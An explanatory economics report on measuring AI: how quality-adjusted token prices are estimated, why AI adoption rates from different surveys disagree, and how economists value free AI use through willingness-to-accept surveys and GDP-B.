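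Du finds a similar split between cheap and expensive models. The price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no clear downward trend. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price drops to $4 leaves the category, and the definition partly produces the result. The stable prices of successive models from the same company are better evidence for the lack of a downward trend.

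However, not all customers move to the best model. In late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter used models with an average score of 0.51, while translation customers used models averaging 0.32 and paid only 17 cents per million input tokens. Once a cheap model translates well enough, further progress at the frontier does not raise translation revenue, and competition between adequate models can lower it.

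### The price cuts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the large labs began cutting the prices of models already on sale. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI lowered the input price of its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $1 to 20 cents per million tokens, and that of its mid-tier model, Terra, from $2.50 to $2. It left its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to 75 cents within weeks of its launch, as an introductory offer. Anthropic cancelled a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3.

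Ramp, which makes software that businesses use to manage their spending, tracks what its customers actually pay for AI tokens. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that their average price fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September. To keep their spending constant, these businesses would have had to use about 70 percent more tokens.

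An average price can fall because sellers charge less or because buyers choose cheaper models, and Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, sees both. Frontier models' share of use dropped from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Even if all other models had been free, that shift alone could not have lowered the average price by more than 15 percent. Over about the same period, the average price fell 38 percent for OpenAI's models and 22 percent for Anthropic's. Most of the decline therefore probably came from price cuts, or from buyers switching to cheaper models within the frontier and non-frontier groups.

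Some companies now steer employees away from frontier models by default because mid-tier models are, in Kharazian's words, "also really good". Better AI can reduce revenue in this way. As mid-tier models improve, more jobs can be done without the most expensive models, and customers who switch pay less for equally good work.

The research firm Silicon Data publishes a similar index of the average price in dollars per million tokens, which journalists have sometimes misread. In June, Fortune cited it as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, but it was the average price of a token that had doubled, which could happen even if total spending fell. The index later dropped to 97 cents, less than half its early-summer peak, according to Iceclog's *AI Token Prices Hit Record Lows as Competition Drives Down the Cost*. The average price changed mostly because of which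 models people bought and how hard the sellers competed. Treating it as a sign of quality would wrongly imply that AI became twice as good in half a year and then lost all of the gain.

### Price per token and price per finished task

Customers want finished work, and the number of tokens a job takes varies enormously. If a customer repeats failed attempts until one succeeds, the expected cost of a finished task is

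cost per task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens, uses 4 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task costs $8 on average. A second model costs $5 per million tokens but uses only 1 million per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, so each completed task costs $5.56 on average. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, argues that this happens in practice. Rolfes estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 was the best value at a fixed standard of quality, at about $2.56 for a typical business task, even though its tokens were among the most expensive on the market.

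Reasoning models widened the gap between the two prices because they work through a problem at length before answering, and the customer pays for the tokens this uses. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how these models often do better the longer they run, so people spend more to get the best results even as the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 price estimates because comparing them with other models on price per token would have been misleading.

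Agents use even more tokens because they work in many steps and reread much of their earlier work at each one. DoiT, a cloud consultancy, cites a study by Bai and colleagues in which agents used up to 1,000 times as many tokens on coding tasks as models did when they only chatted or reasoned about code. Token use varied up to 30-fold between runs. Ordinary requests have grown too. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* reports that the median input on OpenRouter rose from about 1,500 tokens in late 2023 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and that outputs tripled in length.

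Even the amount of text in a token can vary between models. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens, and a new one may split the same sentence into more tokens, so that each covers less text. *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that such a change in Claude Opus 4.7 raised bills by up to 35 percent at the same list price.

Researchers disagree about whether finished work has become cheaper. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completed tasks falls 13-fold a year, a figure that already accounts for changes in token use. In the earlier Epoch AI analysis, the cost of running a whole benchmark fell about as fast as the price per token; the largest gap was 200 times a year against 400. But the OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI may be rising because agents consume so many tokens.

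The cost of a fixed task has very probably fallen, because buyers have more and more ways to get it done. The cost of the average task can rise at the same time, because customers now give models longer and harder jobs, which, as Epoch AI points out, often need more steps. Both a rising cost per task and a falling price per token may therefore reflect greater capability. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September that she would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work, according to Roytburg. Prices for completed work would be easier to compare over time, provided the tasks stayed the same.

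### How statisticians adjust for quality

Statisticians faced the same problem long before AI. In a 1996 study of the history of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light itself in lumen-hours, a unit that combines brightness and time. Conventional price indices tracked what people bought to light their homes, such as candles, lamp oil and electricity. He found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, because they missed most of the gain when people switched to much more efficient kinds of lamp. Tokens are more like lamp oil than light, because customers buy them for what they produce.

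#### Matched models

The standard way to keep quality constant is to compare each product only with itself. A statistician records a product's price in January and again in February, and averages the changes over all products on sale in both months. This matched-model method works well for goods that change slowly, such as flour, but it misses improvements that arrive in new products, because a new product has no earlier price to compare with. Suppose a lab sells one model at $3 and replaces it with another at $3 that is twice as good. The index does not change when the new model arrives or afterwards.

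On average, 30 percent of frontier AI models have been replaced every month, according to the OECD (2025). In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices for text and code models to measure how much this turnover matters. A matched-model index fell only 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

#### Hedonic regression

The alternative is hedonic regression, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then removes its effect from the price. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability scale and fitted the equation

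ln p = α + β × capability + δ

to the prices, with a separate δ for each month. The coefficient β shows how much more a more capable model costs. In Zhu's main estimate it was typically about 0.56, so a model one standard deviation higher on the scale cost around 75 percent more. The changes in δ show how prices moved for a model of constant capability.

The average log list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, while their capability gains, valued using β, were worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall in price of about 40 percent a year that came entirely from better models.

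A weakness of hedonic regression is that it depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their ranking, and benchmark scores measure those differences poorly. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks and found signs in six of them that developers may have trained models on the test questions. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the analysis it cut the estimated price decline from 59 to 32 percent a year.

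Rapid turnover also makes the index volatile. Two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the decline, mainly because of new releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide. If a model can do something that no earlier model could do at any price, there is no earlier price to compare, so using a regression means extending the scale and assuming that the old relation between price and capability still holds.

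#### Why the estimates differ so much

Expressed as the number of times cheaper AI becomes in a year, the estimates range from barely more than 1 to 50:

| Source | What is held constant | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmark score, cheapest model | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Performance on tasks, cheapest route | From 2023 | 13 |
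| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score | To 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| OECD | Quality index, language models | January 2024 to April 2026 | about 2 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability scale, all listed models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, matched models | Each model compared with itself | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

The high estimates follow the cheapest model that passes a threshold, so they show what buyers could save by always switching to that model. The OECD and hedonic figures describe the wider market, including expensive models that few people may use. In a check on 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025, Zhu found that prices fell sevenfold a year when each model counted equally and 22-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the estimate of a 1.7-fold annual fall is too low for the models people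 actually choose. The period also matters, since the prices of even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's main data fell by only about 37 to 57 percent a year.

The threshold estimates are the better guide to how accessible a known ability has become. A broad price index, ideally weighted by use, is better for converting a country's AI spending into a quantity of AI services. Neither shows how fast frontier capability is growing, because both measure the cost of abilities that already exist.

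### How US agencies treat AI prices

Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, comparing prices of the same product over time, and makes no hedonic correction for changes in quality. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription from $10 to $13 a month. If statisticians treat it as the same product, they record a 30 percent price rise. That is real inflation for a customer who never uses the assistant, but a customer who values it at $20 a month is getting a better deal than before.

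Official software prices have risen at record speed. The index for computer software and accessories was 14.5 percent higher in May 2026 than a year earlier, according to Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026). It had been falling for a quarter of a century until November 2025. The category also includes flash drives, which have become much more expensive as AI companies buy up memory chips, so the jump does not measure AI prices. AI can raise the software index by making hardware more expensive, even while the price of a given AI ability falls.

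*Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a note for the Federal Reserve by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), examines the category's unprecedented contribution to inflation between November 2025 and March 2026. According to Livewire Markets' *The tech boom is boosting US inflation*, they judged that measurement problems could explain between a quarter and well over half of that contribution.

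The error's effect on measured inflation depends on the category's weight in each index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave it a weight of only 0.027 percent in the consumer price index in December 2024, so a 14.5 percent rise adds about 0.004 percentage points to inflation. The weight is far larger in the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which statisticians also use to adjust consumer spending for inflation in calculating real GDP. Livewire Markets estimates that software and accessories added 0.2 percentage points to core inflation over a year, which implies a weight of more than 1 percent.

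The choice of price index also changes how much AI an economy appears to use. If spending on AI doubles while its quality-adjusted price falls 40 percent, the real quantity rises 3.3-fold. If the same spending is adjusted with a matched-model index that falls 7 percent, the quantity appears to rise 2.2-fold.

Better methods exist but are still experimental. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested hedonic models for the producer prices of cloud computing in 2023, and presented them as something the bureau might adopt later. In 2026, Makridis and Brynjolfsson proposed using AI benchmark scores to adjust software prices. Zhu considers such an adjustment feasible with public data, but an agency would have to publish which benchmarks it chose and how it treated errors in the scores, since those choices alone can nearly halve the measured fall in prices.

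## What do adoption rates count?

Adoption rates count people or firms instead of dollars, so they avoid the problem of adjusting prices for quality. But every survey defines a user differently, and the main US rates for 2026 range from 25 to 62 percent.

The lowest rate comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, gives its latest figure as 25.0 percent. Gallup, a polling company, asks employees about AI at work and reports a rate of 53 percent for August 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, track the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Their rate rose from 45 percent in August 2024 to 62 percent in May 2026, according to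 Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of their research. Ramp, the spending-software company, uses its customers' payments rather than a survey. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October.

| Series | What counts as adoption | Sample | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks | About 20,000 responses per round, from businesses of all sizes | 25.0%, reported December 2026 |
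| Gallup | An employee uses AI at work a few times a year or more | Random sample of employees on Gallup's panel | 53%, August 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues, adults | An adult uses generative AI, at work or elsewhere; no period stated | About 5,000 adults per quarter, from an online panel | 62%, May 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues, workers | A worker uses generative AI for their job; no period stated | Workers in the same survey | 45%, May 2026 |
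| Ramp AI Index | A business paid for an AI product or service that month | More than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp | 56.8%, October 2026 |

### Firms, workers and people

Much of the variation in adoption rates comes from what is counted. Suppose a town's only employers are 19 shops with 5 employees each and one factory with 105. Only the factory uses AI, and 20 of its employees use it. Then 5 percent of the town's firms have adopted AI, 10 percent of its workers use it, and 52.5 percent of its workers work for a firm that uses it.

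The US economy resembles this town. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27 percent of workers. Fewer than 1 percent of firms have at least 250 employees, and they employ 56 percent of workers. These large firms are also the most likely to use AI. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 percent of them did, when the overall rate was between 17 and 20 percent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) gives both kinds of rate from the same Census survey. Around the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but weighting firms by number of employees raised the rate to 32 percent.

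Weighting by employment can't explain all the differences. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 1,000 executives and found an employment-weighted rate of 78 percent. Its question named seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, so a warehouse with robots could count as an adopter even if nobody there had used a chatbot. For language models that generate text, the rate was 54 percent. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, which would raise the figures.

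Global surveys of managers give even higher rates. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that 36 percent of them work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The survey's measure also counts organisations that use AI in only one function.

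Ramp's rate is more than twice the Census Bureau's, even though Ramp's test is stricter in one respect, because it counts only businesses that pay for AI. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are not typical businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's index as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but the index covers only businesses that use Ramp.

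### Period and frequency

The same survey can give very different adoption rates depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. In August 2026, 53 percent of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week, and 16 percent daily. The 53 percent includes someone who only asks a chatbot for help with a report each quarter.

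Bick and colleagues ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" without specifying how recent or regular the use must be. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers said yes. According to Allen, 35 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it daily that week. Most people who answer yes are therefore weekly users, so the question probably excludes many of the occasional users whom Gallup counts.

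Adoption rates also depend on whether people who have only tried AI count as users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 workers in the summer of 2026 and found that 45 percent used AI for work at least once a month. Including another 10 percent who had tried it only once or twice would have raised the rate to 55 percent.

How researchers recruit respondents is another source of error. Lazer and colleagues and Bick and colleagues both use online panels that aren't random samples, and people who take online surveys may use AI more than others do. This problem may be small for Bick and colleagues. Their full paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), reports a rate of ChatGPT use that closely matches the rate in a survey that sampled home addresses at random and included people without internet access. Surveys sometimes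 disagree even about whether use is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one recent survey in which the share of workers using generative AI fell, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found continued growth.

Some estimates of the number of users also rely on adoption rates. In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues multiplied the adult rate by the US population aged 18 to 64, about 206 million. This gave 99 million users in early 2025, when the rate was 48 percent, and 115 million in late 2025, when it was 56 percent. The May 2026 rate of 62 percent would give about 128 million.

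Adding up AI companies' own user counts would overstate the number of people who use AI, because many people use several products. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed AI users in March 2026, 81 percent used ChatGPT, 55 percent Gemini, 19 percent Claude and 16 percent Grok. Adding up those four products' users would give about 1.7 times the number of AI users surveyed.

### The effect of wording

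Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. A furniture maker whose staff used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

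The new wording raised the adoption rate by about 70 percent, roughly as much as the old series had risen in the year to September 2025 (68 percent). A chart that joined the two series would therefore show a sudden increase in AI use that didn't happen. The change also altered comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the rate jumped by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, probably because manufacturers use AI more in their offices than on the production line.

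Since the change, the rate has risen from about 18 percent at the end of 2025 to 25 percent on the same question, so this increase is much better evidence of growth. Lichtenberg reports that adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than the firms predicted six months earlier.

Differences in survey wording also confused comparisons between the United States and Europe. Americans used AI more than Europeans in worker surveys, but Europe seemed to be ahead in firm surveys. In the main European survey, firms report whether they use any of eight AI technologies for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it for marketing and sales and about 21 percent for production. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed compared production use alone and found that the US rate in early 2025 was about 7 percent and the EU average about 4 percent, so the United States was ahead on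 that measure too.

The same economists conclude that the old question created most of the apparent gap between high AI adoption by US workers and low adoption by US firms. The evidence only partly supports this. They predicted that 34 percent of US firms would report using AI if asked a broad question, based on how use in production relates to use for any purpose in Europe. The Census Bureau's new question found half that. A list of technologies may remind respondents of uses they would otherwise forget, and special Census surveys with more detailed questions do find higher rates, but it is still unclear how much of the remaining gap this explains.

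AI built into other software is especially hard to count. A search engine may show an AI-written summary above its results without the user asking for one, and survey respondents mostly have to decide for themselves whether seeing one counts as using AI. The FRED Blog notes that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features in other products. If a company adds an AI assistant to a program that millions of people already use, measured adoption may not change. It may then rise a year later, without any increase in use, because people have learned to call the program AI.

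### Adoption and intensity

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 500 use AI. In the first year, each user sends and receives 20,000 tokens a week, for a total of 10 million. In the second year, 450 of them use the same amount, but 50 programmers start using agents, and each programmer now uses 1.82 million tokens a week. The weekly total rises to 100 million tokens, and the programmers, a tenth of the users, account for 91 percent of it. Token use has grown tenfold, but the adoption rate is still 50 percent and the typical user's consumption hasn't changed.

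Ramp's data show a similar concentration. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. In October, firms in the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, about 625 times the $16.32 spent by the median firm, yet both kinds of firm count equally as adopters. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) put the top group's July spending at more than 600 times the typical firm's. Spending therefore seems to have grown by a similar percentage in both groups, which amounts to about $2,800 more per employee at the top and about $4 more at the median.

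Token use can also grow quickly while adoption barely rises. In October, the adoption rate rose by one percentage point. Token spending by Ramp's customers grew 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, while the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent. If that price fall applied to both companies, the number of tokens these customers used rose by more than a quarter.

Hours of use are easier to interpret than tokens, because an agent can use a great many tokens on a small job. In early 2026, 43 percent of US workers used AI on the job, but that use took up only 5.2 percent of all US work hours, according to St. Louis Fed figures that TechInformed cites. If AI users work average hours, they use it for about 12 percent of their work time, or just under five hours in a 40-hour week. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 percent of workers say AI saves them eight or more hours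 a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of the hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, which may be wrong, but a survey that asked only whether people use AI would not show how unevenly the savings are spread.

Daily use of AI at work has recently grown faster than overall adoption. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 45 percent of employees used AI at least a few times a year in August 2025 and 10 percent used it daily. A year later the figures were 53 and 16 percent, so the share of employees using AI grew by about a sixth and the share using it daily grew by more than half. Better models could have caused this, but so could habit, since people who have learned to use AI for one task tend to try it on others.

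The timing of use gives some indication of whether AI works independently. If agents worked around the clock, about 14 percent of token use would fall on Sundays. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sundays' share of token use among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as their share of card payments. Most AI use at these firms therefore seems to begin with an employee at work. These figures do not show how long an agent could work alone, because an employee may give it a long task on a weekday morning and have the result by evening.

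### What adoption shows about capability

Changes in the overall adoption rate show little about changes in AI capability. The rate can't pass 100 percent, and some occupations are already near that limit. Equitable Growth reports that 87 percent of computer and information research scientists use AI, so their rate can rise by at most 13 points however much the models improve. The rate also rises when employers encourage AI use or when a company offers a free version. A worker who used a chatbot to correct emails in 2023 and now gives an agent a day's worth of programming counts as one user both times.

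Adoption rates for particular tasks give more detail. Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks listed for their occupation in a US government-sponsored database, and asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. Among nearly 14,000 workers, AI use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61 percent), preparing research reports (61 percent) and analysing data to identify trends (58 percent). No workers reported using it to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients. But the survey covers only generative AI, so a self-driving truck would not count.

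High adoption of AI for a task is decent evidence that AI is usable for it, since many workers keep choosing it. Low adoption is much weaker evidence that AI can't do the task. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, though a measure of how well AI suits their work predicted 61 percent. Concerns about sensitive records may explain much of the gap. No task had more than 70 percent of its workers using AI, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks had more than half. Workers who do the same task can mostly buy the same models, so differences in whether they use AI must come largely from the workers and their employers.

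AI companies have also used records of conversations to study which tasks people use AI for. Studies in 2025 analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude (Handa et al.), ChatGPT (Chatterji et al.) and Microsoft's Copilot (Tomlinson et al.). These records show what people asked for, which avoids the memory errors in surveys. But they count conversations instead of people and contain no information about people who don't use AI.

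When Bick and colleagues compared the three company studies and their own survey, the correlation between any two sets of results was below 0.4. They attribute much of this to how the companies classify conversations. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a contract is drafting a legal document, but software that has only the text may classify the task as editing. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the companies' data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. A Google study of Gemini followed in 2026, but its task-level data are not public.

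Conversation records are more reliable for measuring broad activities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that seeking information, practical guidance and writing make up more than three-quarters of consumer messages in the ChatGPT study, and these were also the most common uses in their own survey. For specific kinds of work, Bick and colleagues' survey is better because it records each person's occupation.

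Even this survey is better evidence of where AI is usable than of how fast it is improving. The ranking of tasks by adoption stayed stable from August 2025 to May 2026, while AI companies released much better coding agents. A sudden rise in AI use for one kind of work would be more informative, and Ramp's data contain a possible example. Customer service and support teams accounted for 0.8 percent of classified AI spending in June 2026 and 13.3 percent in October. Models may have become good enough to answer customers' questions, but Kharazian expects such work to suit cheaper, faster models, so falling prices may explain the rise just as well.

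## What is free and cheap use of AI worth to its users?

Someone who would hardly notice losing their chatbot counts as much in an adoption rate as someone who relies on it every day. Payments distinguish the two better, but only about 3 percent of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to New England Public Media (2026), which cites the Bank of America Institute's data on the bank's customers. Revenue and GDP leave out almost all of the value that people who don't pay get from AI.

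GDP values output at market prices, so a free answer from a chatbot counts as zero. If advertisements fund the chatbot, the advertisers' payments are normally a business cost, not final output.

Free products can reduce GDP while making people better off. In the conference talk *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson (2025) gives the example of Wikipedia replacing encyclopedias that people used to buy. Suppose 100 people each pay $30 a month for proofreading, and a free chatbot replaces the service. Another 200 people, who would have paid $10 a month each on average, start using the chatbot too. Spending on proofreading falls by $3,000 a month, and GDP falls with it unless people spend the savings on something else. But consumer surplus rises by $5,000 a month, of which $3,000 is money saved and $2,000 is the benefit to the new users.

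### Putting a price on a month without AI

Because free use has no market price, economists ask people how much they would need to be paid to give it up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about 1,900 US users of generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. A single yes-or-no answer gives little information about that person's willingness to accept (WTA), but with about 270 people per offer, the researchers could estimate how acceptance rises with the payment.

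They fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities:

share who accept $p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

Here α sets the general level of acceptance and β sets how strongly it responds to a higher offer. The median WTA is the payment that half of users would accept, which works out as e^(−α/β). The mean WTA is the area under the curve of refusals:

mean WTA = ∫ (1 − share who accept $p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

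The area gives the mean because a user who values AI at $30 refuses every offer below $30, and so adds $30 to the total. A subscriber who gives up AI also saves the subscription fee, so in principle the answers are already net of what people pay.

The mean was $124.50 a month. The researchers multiplied it by their estimate of the number of US users, which comes from separate adoption surveys, and then by 12:

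$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion a year

The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion. The higher value per user accounts for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase, growth in the number of users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for the rest. The totals exclude the value of AI to users over 64, because the headcount stops at that age.

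In a third survey, from July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the annual surplus at $183 billion. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, but the number of users had grown by more. If they used the May adoption rate of 62 percent, or about 128 million people, the mean value per user was about $119 a month.

### A total that depends on a few users

The March median was about $11 a month, so half of users would give up every AI tool for less than the price of a typical subscription. If everyone valued AI at the median, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Most of the total comes from a minority who say they would need hundreds of dollars to give up AI.

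The published mean and median together imply that β is about 0.41. This is a very flat curve, on which the share of refusals falls slowly as the offers rise. Whenever β is 1 or less, the area under the curve keeps growing without limit as the highest payment rises, so the model has no finite mean until someone chooses a cap. With the same curve and number of users, different caps give very different totals:

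| Highest payment counted | Mean WTA per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38 | $53 billion |
| $400 | $106 | $147 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and some of those users may indeed value AI at far more. But the fitted curve implies that 17 or 18 percent would refuse $500, which is more than the survey found, and this pushes the mean up.

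The cap may also explain much of the growth in value per user since 2025. In *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, Collis reports the same $98 mean from a survey he dates to the end of 2024, in which offers ranged from $1 to $400. In that survey, 50.6 percent of users refused $3 and 46.5 percent refused $7, which fits the median of $3.39 that the later paper gives for July 2025. The two may well be the same survey. If so, the 2025 mean counts no value above $400, and the March 2026 mean under the same cap is about $106. Value per user would then have risen by about 8 percent, not 27 percent.

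The median doesn't depend on the cap, and it rose a lot, to $11. The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper gives two medians for 2025, $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in parts of its text. The rise is more than threefold from the first figure and about fivefold from the second. A smaller survey in December 2024 gave a median of only 52 cents. Yet Brynjolfsson's talk, which used data from December 2024 and March 2025, put the median for ChatGPT alone at $25, a result he labelled very preliminary. The same people can't need more money to give up one chatbot than to give up all of them, so the samples or methods must have differed considerably. The level of the median is therefore hard to trust, but its rise between the two main surveys is better evidence that typical users came to value AI more.

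### Would people really take the money?

Nobody in the AI surveys had to go without AI, and people may answer differently when an offer is real. Researchers have tested this with Facebook. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018), some participants had to give up Facebook for a set period to receive their payment. A later study in 13 countries gave each participant a 1 in 50 chance of receiving a real offer. About 400 people deactivated their accounts in exchange for a total of $20,000.

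Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when the offer was real as when it was hypothetical. The AI figures come from hypothetical offers, so they could also be far too low, though the ratio for AI may differ. The type of offer also affects comparisons between products. US users' median value for Facebook was about $38 a month in a real-offer experiment in 2016 and 2017, compared with $11 for AI, but dividing the Facebook figure by 3.5 to adjust for the real offer gives about $11 too.

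The respondents came from Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys. Quotas matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but like other online panels, it may still contain too many heavy users of AI. A quarter of respondents had access to a paid subscription, including subscriptions paid for by employers. Regular users value AI much more than occasional ones do, so even a modest excess of heavy users would raise the mean. Embarrassment can lower it. Ash, Capozza and Galletta, in *Demand for Conversational AI*, find that stigma makes people understate their interest in some uses, especially AI companionship.

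Respondents also imagine losing every AI tool at once. This suits a measure of the value of AI as a whole, because someone who lost only ChatGPT could easily switch to Gemini. But they imagine losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might demand $200 to give up AI if doing so meant falling behind classmates who kept it, and much less if the whole class gave it up. Adding up such answers would overstate what the class as a whole gains from AI.

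It is also unclear how to convert the value of a month's access to AI into the value of a year's. Most people can put off a difficult letter or a coding project for a month but not for a year, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that users might value a year's access at more than twelve times a month's. But people who lost AI for a year would also have time to find substitutes, which could lower that value.

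### How much do the companies keep?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the 2025 global consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, excluding sales to businesses. Nearly half of the respondents use AI for work, so the surplus includes benefits at work. If the revenue figure were as described, it would leave out what employers pay for those benefits, and the comparison would be uneven.

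But the figure comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2025) of worldwide end-user spending on generative AI models, which includes spending by organisations. Gartner (2026) later put the 2025 total at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Even the 2026 forecast is low compared with the companies' own figures, since OpenAI and Anthropic together booked about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that pace they would take in $108 billion a year from customers of all kinds worldwide. The $183 billion surplus for US users is still larger, but by a factor of less than two rather than twelve.

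We want to compare US consumers' benefit with what they pay, and neither ratio does that. Their benefit is probably high relative to what they pay, since so few households pay anything, but we can't calculate the ratio from these figures.

The researchers expected consumers to get most of the gains because of a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, which estimated that innovators kept only about 3 percent of what society gained from major new technologies between about 1950 and 2000. Competitors copy new products and push prices down, so buyers get most of the benefit. Collis calculates a similar split for AI in 2024, with about 93 percent going to consumers. That share is $97 billion of consumer surplus out of a total that also includes about $7 billion of US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*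 (2025).

However, Nordhaus's estimate concerns the returns that innovators keep, while Collis counts revenue, and an AI company may spend most or all of its revenue on chips and staff. Multiplying a lab's profit by 33 would not give the value of its models either, because the 3 percent is an average over many technologies and a company with few rivals can keep more. If competition among AI companies increases, their share can shrink while the benefit to users grows.

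### Adding the benefits to GDP

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to include such gains in a measure of the whole economy. It starts with market income and adds an estimated income from free goods:

T = p·q + w·z

Here p and q are the prices and quantities of goods that people buy, z is the quantity of free goods, and w is the value per unit of those free goods, which researchers estimate from choice experiments. Growth in GDP-B is the ratio of T in one period to T in the previous period, adjusted for inflation. Suppose market income stays at $1,000 while a new free service gives users $5 of benefits. GDP-B then grows by 0.5 percent, while GDP doesn't grow.

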